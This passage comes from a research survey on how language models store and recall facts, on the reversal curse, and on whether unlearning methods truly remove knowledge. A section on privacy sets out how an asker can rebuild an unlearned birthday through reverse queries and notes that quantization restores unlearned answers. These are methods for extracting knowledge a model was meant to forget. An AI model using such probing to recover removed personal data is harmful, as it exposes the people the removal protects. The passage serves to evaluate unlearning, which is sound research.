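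Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring the output of one feed-forward network in the middle layers at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention later copies it to the last token.

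Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from there to the answer. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and about as many for GPT-J, and blocked attention between chosen tokens in a few layers at a time. Their results suggest three steps, which they illustrate with the prompt "Beats Music is owned by":

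1. In the early layers, the feed-forward networks add facts about the subject to the state at its last token. When Geva and colleagues translated these states into words, nearly half of the top 50 were words that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Switching off a run of early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%.
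2. Information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the later layers, attention at the last token uses the relation to pick out one of the subject's attributes, "Apple". Blocking attention to the subject in these layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

The third step does more than copy an already prominent word. Just before attention picks out the right answer, that answer ranks on average about 1,000th among the words the subject's state encodes. In GPT-2, for 68.2% of the prompts, the right answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer. Geva and colleagues therefore credit attention with storing some of the facts, whereas Meng and colleagues credit the feed-forward layers.

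Where this happens varies between models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found much the same pattern in GPT-J as in GPT-2 XL, except that attention also had a strong early effect at the subject's last token, probably because the model is assembling a name from several tokens. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of the early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more in models based on Qwen. Finding where a fact is active also doesn't show where it is stored. Geva and colleagues cite earlier work by Hase and colleagues, who could change a fact by editing weights outside the places that tracing had identified.

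### Recall that starts from the object

All of these prompts give the subject and ask for the object. Geva and colleagues compared prompts that begin with the subject to prompts in which it comes later, such as "The headquarter of WWE is in", and found that information about the subject reached the last token in the same layers. But only the word order differs, and the quoted prompt is still a direct question because it gives the subject, WWE.

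If a reverse question works in the same way, the object takes the role of the subject. For "Apple is the owner of", the early layers would have to add "Beats Music" to the state at "Apple". The weights that add "Apple" to the state at "Beats Music" don't do this, because they respond to a different name. The model would then answer the reverse question by ordinary recall from a second entry. Meng and colleagues hold this view. They write that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same statement with the Space Needle first, and that changing both takes two edits. They mention this as a limitation of ROME and don't report a separate test of it.

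An object such as "73 seconds" fits the account less well because it isn't a name, and many facts about other subjects involve seconds. A model probably has to combine "73 seconds" with "space shuttle" and "broke apart" before it can retrieve Challenger. The tracing studies don't show where in the network that would happen.

The attention heads that Geva and colleagues examined offer a glimpse of both directions in one place. A head is one of several units that make up an attention layer. They summarised each head as a table with a number for every pair of tokens. If $W$ is the head's weight matrix and $e_t$ the vector for token $t$, the number for the pair $(t,u)$ is

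$$G_{tu}=e_t^\top W e_u$$

One head in GPT-2 has high numbers for Illinois to Chicago and for Chicago to Illinois, and the same is true of Finland and "Finnish". This formula looks like the bilinear score, but it gives $e_t^\top W e_u$ for the first direction and $e_u^\top W e_t$ for the second. These are equal for every pair only if $W$ is symmetric. Changing $W$ to reduce one may barely affect the other, as in the calculation with overlapping vectors that Zhu and colleagues' model led to. A single head can therefore store both directions separately.

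A model can also learn that two relations are inverses without being able to recall a fact from both ends. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. The text stated that A is the father of B but not that B is the son of A. With suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?" They had evidently learned how "father" and "son" are related, since no training sentence about that family used "son". But these questions start from A, as the training sentences do, and accuracy dropped sharply when the questions started from B instead.

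### Evidence for separate entries

Training with hidden tokens largely overcomes the reversal curse. It could do so by giving the model a shared representation or by adding the missing entry. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried to find out which, using four benchmarks of invented facts. In Simple Reversal, each fact is three tokens, such as "A > B", with 1,000 entities and 20 relations. Nonsense Entities has sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fictional Celebrity uses invented people like those of Berglund and colleagues, and Semantic Structure arranges nonsense categories in a hierarchy, as dogs are a type of mammal.

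They compared next-token prediction with two kinds of masked training. For masked language modelling, in which the model restores hidden tokens from the words on both sides, they used BERT-Large (340 million parameters), except on Simple Reversal, where they trained models from scratch. Masked fine-tuning works with left-to-right models such as Gemma-3 4B. It puts a copy of the text with some words hidden before the full text and trains the model to write the full text. If the copy hides A in "A > B", the model sees B before it has to write A, so the training text also presents the fact in reverse order.

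Both kinds of training did much better in reverse than next-token prediction. Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without ever hiding the source, the entity that a reverse question asks for. In "A > B", the source is A. The table shows reverse accuracy on the three benchmarks that allow this change:

| Benchmark | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
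|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

So the model has to be trained to predict A from B, and having both entities in the input isn't enough. If predicting B from A had strengthened a link that works both ways, the model should have given at least some correct reverse answers. Training on the prediction also mattered in the forward direction. In a separate test, a masked model that always had B in its input but never had to predict it scored 0% when asked to complete "A >", although that exact sequence was in its training data.

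This requirement alone doesn't prove that the entries are separate. On the celebrity benchmark, a model that never predicts a source may get no training in producing the invented names, and could fail for that reason. The problem is probably smaller in Simple Reversal, if the same entities are sources in some facts and targets in others.

Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded feed-forward activations at the point where the model gives its answer, once for "A > B" and once for the reverse, and measured the angle between them, averaged over 20 facts. The angle between the two directions of a fact was large. After masked fine-tuning, facts with the same source were closer together. In the masked language models, the reverse of a fact was about as distant as an unrelated fact.

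A regular step might still connect two distant states, just as the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen" in some word vectors. To check this, the researchers subtracted the state for the reverse from the state for the original fact, and trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from those between two separate facts. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts or from facts with the same relation. In the masked language models, it mainly confused reversals with facts that had the same source. The researchers conclude that both kinds of training add a second entry, though they note that a linear classifier would miss a more complicated connection.

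The measurements have another weakness. When the model answers, one state is about to produce B and the other A, so they should differ even if the model calculated both from the same stored link. With the bilinear score, the model answers a direct question by comparing $M_r^\top s$ with possible objects, and a reverse question by comparing $M_r o$ with possible subjects. These two vectors can point in very different directions even though both use the same matrix. The distances are therefore evidence against a single state that represents the whole fact, but not against shared weights. The need to train on the source is stronger evidence than these distances.

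Theory for masked diffusion models points the same way, although it speaks of shared storage. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* considers a one-layer model that has to restore A from B. The support that B gives to A is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ is a stored number and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from the hidden position $i$ to the position $j$ of B. Only the attention depends on word order. If training hides A in "A is B", it raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same number when A is missing from "B is A".

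The model uses the same entry for both word orders but a separate entry for each direction of recall, and it restores B from A using $Y_{B,A}$. These separate entries would explain why forward edits hardly changed the reverse answers of Guo and colleagues' diffusion models.

### Small models with a shared structure

The best evidence for a shared representation comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained left-to-right models with 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families. Each family had ten people, linked by eight relations such as husband, daughter and mother. For half of the families, the training text included all 36 facts. For the other half, it omitted every statement of who someone's father or mother was, so the models had to infer this from statements about sons and daughters.

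All 27 models were trained with the same left-to-right objective and learned the training text perfectly, but their performance on the missing facts depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so discourages solutions that need large ones. With weight decay below 1.0, every model had the reversal curse. Above 1.0, depending on the random seed, some models still had it and others answered almost all of the questions about the missing facts.

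Kim and colleagues compared a model that scored above 98% with one that scored below 40%. They tested three ways a relation might connect the states at the subjects' and objects' names: a linear map from one to the other, a fixed step between them, and the bilinear score. A method using only the family name and the relation would be right a third of the time. In the higher-scoring model, the bilinear score was right more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, while the other two methods stayed near or below a third. None of the three worked well in the lower-scoring model.

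The transpose of the matrix for "husband" also worked as a matrix for "wife", and the product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" worked for "father", since a mother's husband is the father. Neither operation worked in the unsuccessful model.

To test whether changes carry over to related facts, the researchers made 50 edits, each adjusting the output weights of one feed-forward layer to give a woman a new husband from the same family. Models with and without the reversal curse almost always learned the new husband, but only those without it also named the woman as his wife and him as the children's father. Across models, accuracy with the bilinear score strongly predicted how well edits spread ($R^2=0.939$). Editing worked best in layers 1–4, earlier than layers 6–9, where the structure was clearest.

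These edits resemble the London question, because they test whether the model names the wife when given the new husband. Kim and colleagues don't report whether it still names her when given the old husband, which matters most for unlearning. The high correlation also doesn't prove that the models use the bilinear structure to answer, because stronger weight decay could have produced both the structure and the consistent edits. A more direct test would be to disrupt the structure and see whether the reverse answers disappear. Kim and colleagues suggest a version of this for future work, targeting attention heads.

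Their result is also consistent with the requirement that Coda-Forno and colleagues found. Each training document lists all the facts about one family, and the training data included each list in 1,000 different orders. A father's name therefore often came after his child's, so the models were often trained to predict it from text that included the child's name, though never as the answer to who the father was. The documents for half of the families also showed how "father" relates to "son". Ordinary text rarely covers a set of relations so completely.

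### Large pretrained models

Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models contain such structures, and think it unlikely that these models store all their knowledge in the same way. Evidence from pretrained models is mostly indirect. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on a finding by Hernandez and colleagues that a simple formula can approximate how a transformer gets from a subject to an object:

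$$o\approx W_r\,s+b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are the same for every subject of a relation. The formula can be read as a one-way map from subject to object, and many relations, such as citizenship, have no unique inverse. However, comparing $W_r s$ with each possible object $o$ gives $o^\top W_r s$, which has the same form as the bilinear score. Success in the forward direction is therefore consistent with both hypotheses. The two directions share a representation only if the model also uses $W_r$ to answer the reverse question, and the formula doesn't show whether it does.

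Behavioural tests have a similar limit. Calderon and colleagues found that nine of the 13 models in their multiple-choice tests did even better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and they take this as a sign that the association works both ways. But a model with only the forward entry could also answer reverse questions correctly by checking each option in turn.

Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, tested whether five open models could choose the right label for a relation, such as "mother" or "child", on 5,457 examples with 27 labels. The models were systematically better at some relations than at their inverses, and replacing the names with invented or masked ones could change the results. We would not expect such a gap if the models used one matrix that worked equally well in both directions. However, choosing a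 label for a relation is a different task from recalling a stored fact, so the results are weak evidence about how the models store facts.

Edits come closer to directly testing whether the two directions share a representation. In Kim and colleagues' small models, editing a fact in one direction also changed the reverse answer when the model had a shared structure. On BAKE, however, the methods that change Llama-2's weights almost never made the new reverse answer the more likely one. If a shared structure also lets edits carry over in large models, Llama-2 probably lacks one for most of those facts. Ma and colleagues got some reverse answers from a pretrained Llama model by training it further with added statements such as "Bob's name is Bob", but by their account this training fills in reverse entries, so the two directions need not share a single link. A more direct test of the shared-representation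 hypothesis would be to fit the bilinear score to a large model's states and check whether the transposed matrix predicts its reverse answers, but Kim and colleagues did this only for the models they trained themselves.

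## Does a surviving reverse answer prove a second stored association?

Unlearning seems to offer a simpler test of whether a model stores a fact once or twice. If a single link served both directions, removing it would remove both answers. NPO and PDU removed most of the direct answers about Challenger but left nearly all the reverse ones, which suggests, but may not prove, that the model had stored the two directions separately.

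This argument assumes that the direct answers disappeared because training removed the link behind them. But the model could have kept the link and stopped using it to answer direct questions. In-context unlearning shows that this can happen. It produced a gap between the directions in GONE without changing any weights, so the model still had whatever it had stored, whether one link or two. A gap between the directions therefore can't by itself show how a model stores a fact.

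Training could block direct answers in a similar way. A direct question about the disaster contains the name "Challenger" and asks for a detail such as "73 seconds". The model might learn to react to the name in the prompt (a name trigger) or to avoid giving the detail (answer blocking). A reverse question would set off neither, because it gives the detail and asks for the name.

### A reaction to the name

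A model trained on LKF*, the direct-only training set, can easily learn to treat a name as a trigger. "Challenger" appears in every forget question and in none of the retain questions, so that word alone is enough to separate the activations RMU should disturb from those it should preserve.

Peleg and colleagues tested for such a trigger with ten harmless questions that contain the word "Challenger", such as which American carmaker produces the muscle car of that name. They asked each question once with a capital C and once with a small one. The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten capitalised questions. With a small c, it gave plausible answers, such as Dodge for the carmaker, though many were wrong. "Challenger" and "challenger" are different tokens, and RMU had apparently made the model react to only the capitalised one.

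Changing the capital letter can also change how a model interprets a question. The untouched Llama correctly answered that "Challenger Deep" was named after the ship HMS Challenger, but answered "Trieste" when the question said "challenger Deep". Both answers were still readable, so the change of letter alone doesn't explain RMU's gibberish.

A name trigger also explains why the model lost all the other facts about the shuttle, since the test questions about them use its name. It explains, too, why the model could still answer most of the indirect questions, which leave the name out. A separate reverse entry can't explain those answers, because it leads from "73 seconds" to "Challenger", whereas the answer to the indirect question is "73 seconds".

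The event is so famous that the model might have another entry that leads directly from "the disaster of January 1986" to "73 seconds", but that wouldn't explain why the model produces gibberish about a car. RMU's perfect reverse score is weak evidence about storage because the reverse questions don't contain the word that triggers the gibberish.

Researchers could test this explanation without any new training. When the RMU model answers a reverse question, it writes "Challenger" itself, and the name becomes part of the text it is continuing. If the trigger also responds to the model's own output, the text after the name should be gibberish. The reverse score would not reflect this, because the judge counts a fact as revealed even if the rest of the output makes no sense.

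The bare name may not be the whole trigger, though. SUITE's full training set includes harmless questions about the shuttle among its retain examples, so the name no longer distinguishes them from the forget examples. After training on this set, the RMU model still revealed only two facts when asked directly, but 17 when indirect questions also counted and 24 in reverse. It may have learned to react to the name only in certain contexts, or it may have failed to learn the exceptions. The capital-letter test covers only the models trained on LKF*.

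Training might act on the subject's name in particular because a small change there can have a large effect on the answer. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly each token of a question affects the output of Phi-1.3B, a small language model. Their measure is the largest eigenvalue of $gg^\top$, which equals $\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $g$ is the gradient, with respect to a token's vector, of a loss that compares the output before and after a change to that token. On three datasets, the average was 1.9 to 2.6 times as high for the words of the subject as for other words. This doesn't show that unlearning makes its changes at the name, but it makes a name trigger more plausible.

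### Why NPO and PDU need another explanation

The same ten harmless questions produced little sign of a name trigger in the NPO and PDU models. PDU's replies were all fluent, and NPO's were rarely gibberish. If the models had only been reacting to the name, the indirect questions should also have recovered far more than three facts for each method.

A broader trigger that responds to any description of the disaster doesn't fit the results either, because reverse questions also describe the disaster and both models answered nearly all of them.

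The results fit the separate-entry hypothesis if training erased the forward entries. Direct and indirect questions both depend on the link from Challenger to the detail, so both would fail without the forward entry. The model would still answer reverse questions using the intact reverse entry.

Answer blocking predicts the same results. Direct and indirect questions have the same answer, "73 seconds", and NPO and PDU train against that answer but not against "Challenger". So the model could have kept every link, perhaps even a single link that serves both directions, and learned only not to state the details. The model trained with NPO brought up the disaster unprompted in its replies to two of the ten harmless questions, so it still had some knowledge of the event, but this doesn't show that it still had the 25 details.

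A researcher could test for answer blocking by asking unrelated questions that have the same answers. For example, if "O-ring" is one of the unlearned details, the researcher could ask the model what plumbers call a rubber ring with a round cross-section. Failure on such questions would suggest that training had blocked the answer itself. Success would be harder to interpret, because training might have blocked the word only when the subject is a shuttle.

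Even if training did change the stored link, a greater loss of direct answers than reverse ones doesn't prove that the model had two links. The earlier example with a shared matrix showed that gradient ascent on a direct question can weaken the direct answer much more than the reverse one. A surviving reverse answer could therefore come from a single shared link that was only partly weakened. This explanation is less likely for NPO and PDU, which left nearly all the reverse answers in place.

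### Looking for the answer inside the model

If training has only blocked an answer, the model may still retrieve it in an early or middle layer. Wang and colleagues looked for this after gradient ascent. At each layer, they ranked all possible next tokens by probability and recorded the position of the correct answer's first token. That token rose rapidly in the ranking in the middle layers, at a point that varied with the type of knowledge. They concluded that the model still remembered the facts in those layers.

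This is evidence against complete erasure, but not clear evidence of a late block. A late block should push the answer back down before the model replies, but in this experiment the answer still ranked high in the final layers. Gradient ascent may have been too weak to remove it. In another of their tests, Llama-2 7B was trained with gradient ascent to forget 200 questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its outputs still overlapped with the correct answers by 73.2%, compared with 39.6% for a model that had never seen the answers. The average length-adjusted probability of the correct answers was 83.4%, compared with 14.6% for the model that had never seen them.

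Their other explanation for incomplete forgetting is that training lowers the probability of one particular sentence, but the same fact can be stated in many ways. After unlearning, Llama-2 7B gave reworded answers to 40 TOFU questions an average probability of up to 17.5%. The highest average was for DPO, which in this study trained the model to say that it didn't know. When the questions were reworded as well, the averages for six existing methods ranged from 10.3% to 17.9%. There is no corresponding figure for a model that never learned the facts, so it is unclear how much of this probability reflects remaining knowledge rather than what any fluent sentence about an author would receive.

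Wang and colleagues also asked reverse questions about 96 facts that models were meant to forget. The facts came from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset common in research on model editing. For example, if the model had unlearned that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, they asked who William's father was. After unlearning with each of 13 existing methods, the model's answers overlapped with the correct reverse answers by between 82% and 97%. A model fine-tuned without the facts scored 50%.

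The ZsRE results don't include the direct questions for the same facts, so the methods may have failed in both directions. On the study's questions about Harry Potter, the same 13 methods left Llama-2 7B with at least 87% overlap on the exact questions it was supposed to forget. The ZsRE results therefore can't show that the two directions differ, or explain why they would.

Searching for the answer inside a model also requires a baseline, ideally a model trained without the facts. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made a similar comparison for image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They found that models could appear to have forgotten a class of images while their internal representations still differed from those of models retrained without that class.

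### Four tests that could separate the explanations

The table shows what to expect if training on direct questions erased a separate forward entry, created a name trigger or blocked the answer:

| Test | Erased forward entry | Name trigger | Answer blocking | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse question with the name as an option | Correct answer | Failure | Correct answer | Only harmless questions that contain the name |
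| Indirect question | Failure | Correct answer | Failure | Yes, for six methods on Challenger |
| Search for the detail in the hidden states during a direct question | Detail absent | Retrieval disrupted by the name | Detail present, then pushed down | After gradient ascent, without a reverse comparison |
| Relearning reverse answers, then asking direct questions | Direct answers stay lost | Direct answers return if relearning weakens the trigger | Direct answers return if relearning weakens the block | Only relearning on other material |

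The test with options would be easy to add to SUITE, using questions such as "Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff: Atlantis, Challenger or Columbia?" If the name is the trigger, the model should do worse with the options than without them, although options normally make a question easier. The RMU model would probably fail, since it answered the ten harmless questions with gibberish. A control question should include Challenger as a wrong option, for example by asking which shuttle was lost in 2003. If the model also fails that question, the problem is the presence of the name, not the fact about Challenger.

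For NPO and PDU, the options would help less, because the model should succeed whether the entry was erased or the answer was blocked. The indirect questions don't distinguish between the two either, but a search of the hidden states could. If "73 seconds" becomes prominent in the middle layers of the NPO model and then drops sharply, training has blocked an answer that the model still retrieves. If the detail never becomes more prominent than it would in a model that hadn't learned it, erasure is more likely, although the search might miss information stored in an unfamiliar form.

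Researchers could also start the search from the object, giving the model "73 seconds" and looking for "Challenger". This would reveal little about NPO and PDU, whose models already output the name, but it would be more useful for JensUn and JensUn++, which removed most of the reverse answers. If "Challenger" still appeared in the middle layers of those models, that would suggest the missing answers reflect refusal rather than a lost link.

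If a model has lost both directions, relearning could show whether they relied on one shared link or two separate ones. Researchers could retrain the model on the reverse questions for half of the facts, then ask it the direct questions for all of them. If the links are separate, the direct answers should stay lost. If the link is shared, they should return for the retrained half only. If they return for both halves, retraining has probably lifted a general block. Learning a new fact in reverse doesn't normally teach a model the direct answer, a limitation known as the reversal curse, so any direct answer that returns probably comes from knowledge the model already had. The facts would need many different subjects, so that the model couldn't relearn all the reverse answers by repeating one name.

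The existing relearning experiments don't follow this design. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed that retraining on the first name of an unlearned pair can bring back the second, but they kept the names in their original order.

Peleg and colleagues retrained models on the retain questions, which don't include the unlearned facts. The models had previously unlearned all four SUITE topics, with both direct and reverse questions in the forget set. These are some of the results for the 100 facts:

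| Model and method | Direct or indirect, before | After | Reverse, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, JensUn++ | 0 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Ministral, GradDiff | 9 | 16 | 29 | 47 |
| Qwen, JensUn | 4 | 12 | 0 | 11 |

Some of the new answers may be lucky guesses, but probably not all of them are, so unlearning had probably blocked at least some of these facts without erasing them. In the Ministral model trained with JensUn++, answers to direct or indirect questions returned much more often than answers to reverse questions. This could be because the model stores the two directions as separate entries. But the model had also learned to refuse both types of question, and the difference could arise if retraining weakened one refusal more than the other.

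## When should the reverse be forgotten too?

Whether a surviving reverse answer is a failure depends on why someone wanted the model to forget. A publisher may want to undo the effect of its documents, a private person may want a fact about them gone, and a company may only want its product to stop giving certain answers. Each aim has its own standard of success:

| Standard | What the model should match | Reverse answer |
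|---|---|---|
| Data removal | A model trained without certain documents | May stay if other documents support it |
| Fact removal | A model trained without any statement of the fact | Must go |
| Output control | A policy on what the model may say | Depends on the policy |

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call data removal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of knowledge. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) instead want to keep "machine unlearning" for data removal. They also argue that much of what papers on language models call unlearning is output control.

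### Removing documents

Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the documents to remove and $A$ the training procedure. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, the amount of knowledge to remove is

$$\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(q)=a]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus S)}[f(q)=a]$$

where the probabilities allow for the randomness of training. Triantafillou and colleagues use differences of this kind to describe the influence of single training examples. If a thousand documents give the time of Challenger's break-up and a publisher withdraws five, the difference is close to zero for direct and reverse questions alike. The right change to the model is then almost none, and a method that brought either forget rate down to zero would have failed.

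Because of the reversal curse, correct unlearning may remove a fact in only one direction. Suppose 40 documents about an obscure director put her name before her film, and one puts the film first. If the author of that one document withdraws it, a model retrained without it should still name the film when given the director, but may no longer name the director when given the film. Forgetting only the reverse would then be correct. If the other 40 documents are withdrawn instead, the retrained model may keep only the reverse answer, which is the pattern NPO produced on Challenger. Judging whether a gap between the directions is a failure therefore requires a comparison with a retrained model.

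Few of the reverse results allow that comparison. RWKU has no retrained model, as Yoon and colleagues point out, and the SUITE and GONE results compare the unlearned model with the original. The ZsRE test in *Erasing Without Remembering* is an exception. After unlearning, the model's reverse answers were still much closer to the correct ones than the answers of a model fine-tuned without the facts, so the methods removed too little. Where retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues recommend the best available substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it saw the documents. Experimenters can easily save such a copy when they teach the model invented facts themselves.

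### Removing the fact

For fact removal, the reference is a model trained without $S^{\text{full}}$, a larger set that contains every training example expressing the fact. This set includes both "The Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds" and "The shuttle that broke apart after 73 seconds was the Challenger". A model trained on neither could not use the 73 seconds to identify the shuttle, so unlearning must remove the fact in both directions.

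In practice a forget set is only a sample of $S^{\text{full}}$, and the method has to generalise from it to the rest. LKF* is a lopsided sample because it has no examples that go from the detail to the name. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open the question of how large and representative a sample must be for a given method to succeed.

Even when a model has forgotten the fact, the correct score on reverse questions is rarely zero. A model that had never learned which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, but knew that two shuttles were lost, could say "Challenger" about half the time. A model that refuses every such question is further from the reference than one that guesses. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about text-overlap scores, which can be near zero for a model that refuses every question but would not be for a retrained model.

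### Controlling the output

Output control restricts what users can get out of a model but leaves the knowledge in place. Yoon and colleagues accept that this is often enough when exposure is the only risk. An output policy can treat the two directions differently. It might forbid instructions for making a toxic gas but still allow a warning when someone asks what happens if two cleaning products mix. For a home address, it should probably block both "Where does she live?" and "Who lives at this address?", because either answer connects the person with the place.

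Output control may not last if other people can change the model. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, stored the weights of an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory. When the model had been unlearned with NPO, this alone brought back 82.3% of the direct answers it had lost.

### What a reverse answer gives away

A passport number belongs to one person, so a correct reverse answer identifies them, but millions of people may share a birthplace. "Who was born in London?" has so many correct answers that a model might never mention the person whose birthplace it was supposed to forget, even if it had forgotten nothing. A low reverse forget rate on such a relation therefore means very little. The tester has to add identifying details, which risk giving away the answer, as in GONE's questions about citizenship.

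Marriage is its own inverse, so if Alice and Bob are married, "Who is Alice's spouse?" and "Who is Bob's spouse?" are both direct questions, each about a different person. If Alice asks for her marriage to be forgotten, the request can't be met without also changing the model's answers about Bob, who may not have asked for this.

With a birthday, reverse answers can rebuild the direct one. Suppose a model no longer answers "When is her birthday?" but still reliably confirms who was born on a given date. Leave out the year and treat all 366 dates as equally likely. Someone who works through the calendar one date at a time needs about 183.5 questions on average and 365 at most, since after 365 wrong dates only one remains. If the model also confirms whole months, 11 questions at most are enough to find the month and another 30 the day. If it confirms any range of dates, each question can halve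 the list, and nine are always enough:

$$2^8=256<366\le 512=2^9$$

A stored link from a date to a name might not help the model answer questions about ranges of dates, so nine questions may not be enough. But asking 365 questions is easy to automate.

This would still be possible if the model made some errors. If it wrongly confirms 1% of the other dates, asking about every date leaves the right one and, on average, 3.65 wrong ones. A second round with different wording would eliminate most of the wrong ones, provided the errors are independent. Refusals can make things worse, because a model that answers "no" to 365 dates and "I can't answer that" to one reveals the birthday.

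The same search is impractical for a nine-digit passport number if each question can test only one number, because there are a billion possibilities. But someone who has found the number on a lost document needs only one question to learn whose it is. The risk from a reverse answer therefore depends on how many objects are possible and which half of the fact the asker already has.

### Deducing a removed fact from the facts that remain

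Rebuilding a birthday from reverse answers is a simple case of deducing a removed fact from retained ones. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) introduced a general test for this in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. By their definition, a model has deeply unlearned a fact only if the facts it retains, combined with a given set of rules, don't imply it.

The EDU-RELAT dataset has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules. It uses invented families because real databases are incomplete. One database listed some countries as neighbours of others but not the other way round. Such gaps would also affect anyone who built a forget set from a database like this.

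An inverse pair is the one-step case of deep unlearning. If Wyatt's mother is Camila, then Camila's child is Wyatt, and no other fact is necessary. Of the ten rules that Wu and colleagues list for deducing a child, two have this form, one for mothers and one for fathers. The other eight combine two facts, such as who someone's brother is and who the brother's mother is. (Two of the eight would count a child's husband or wife as a child, which is probably a misprint.)

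To score a method, they first look for minimal sets of facts whose removal prevents the deduction. There may be several, and recall is the share of the best-matching set that the method removed. With $U$ as the removed facts and $U^*$ as a minimal set,

$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of all facts outside the best-matching set that the model keeps.

In an extended version of the paper's example, the target is "Camila's child is Wyatt", and the model has also learned that Wyatt's mother is Camila, that Wyatt's father is Xavier and that Camila's husband is Xavier. The mother fact implies the target by itself, while the father and husband facts imply it together. To prevent the deduction, a method therefore needs a recall of 100%, which means removing the target, the mother fact and one of the other two. If it removes only the target and the father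 fact, its recall is two thirds, and the mother fact still implies the target in one step.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the dataset and had each unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time. The table shows the average accuracy once recall had reached at least 80%:

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
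| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama-2 7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the target and subtracts the resulting change in weights. Who's Harry Potter trains a similar copy and lowers the probabilities of words that the copy has become more likely to produce. In the best case, the model lost 23% of the unrelated facts and still did not completely forget the one fact. Removing only the target was much easier, and gradient ascent could do it without losing much else. Part of the difficulty is that deeply unlearning a single fact in this dataset can require removing more than ten others.

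However, these results provide little evidence about reverse questions. One EDU-RELAT question is "Who is Quentin Perry to Richard Perry?", with the answer "Child". The inverse question also contains both names, and its answer is "Father". The model never has to produce a name, which is the step that fails in the reversal curse. The benchmark can show whether the inverse fact survives, but not whether someone who knows only the child's name could get the parent's name from the model.

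Deep unlearning is also stricter than fact removal. A model that had never read that Wyatt is Camila's child could still infer it from knowing who her husband and Wyatt's father are, so even the retrained reference might fail the test. Yoon and colleagues similarly ask whether a model that has unlearned "Paris is the capital of France" should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. One reasonable place to draw the line is between restatements and deductions. "France is the country whose capital is Paris" restates the fact and belongs in $S^{\text{full}}$. The sentence about the Eiffel Tower also depends on where the tower is, and whoever requests the removal has to decide whether to include it.

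### Results from August and September 2026

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit the damage of deep unlearning by removing fewer supporting facts. Its method, DUMIC, searches a model for chains of facts that lead from the subject of a target fact to its object. For example, if Arthur is the father of both Ron and Ginny Weasley, they must be siblings. DUMIC gives each fact a weight that rises with the model's confidence in it, then picks the set with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain it has found.

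They tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. The forgetting score below is 1 for a chain if the model gets any of its facts wrong, and otherwise equals the relative drop in confidence in the chain's weakest fact. "Neighbours" is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same. These are the results for NPO with a retain loss:

| Forget set | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Neighbours | Gemma4-31B: forgetting | Neighbours |
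|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 61.3% | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.883 | 89.1% | 0.583 | 84.4% |

DUMIC kept far more of the neighbouring facts than removing all support did, but its forgetting was weaker. However, its scores are averages over chains, and one intact chain is enough to recover a target. The Qwen model had about 32 known chains per target, so a score of 0.883 could leave three or four of them intact.

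Direction matters at every link of these chains, because the deduction still works if a method removes "Ron is Arthur's son" but leaves "Arthur is Ron's father". Wang and colleagues add missing inverse relations to the graph they use for testing, but their results don't show how often a deduction still worked because of an inverse fact.

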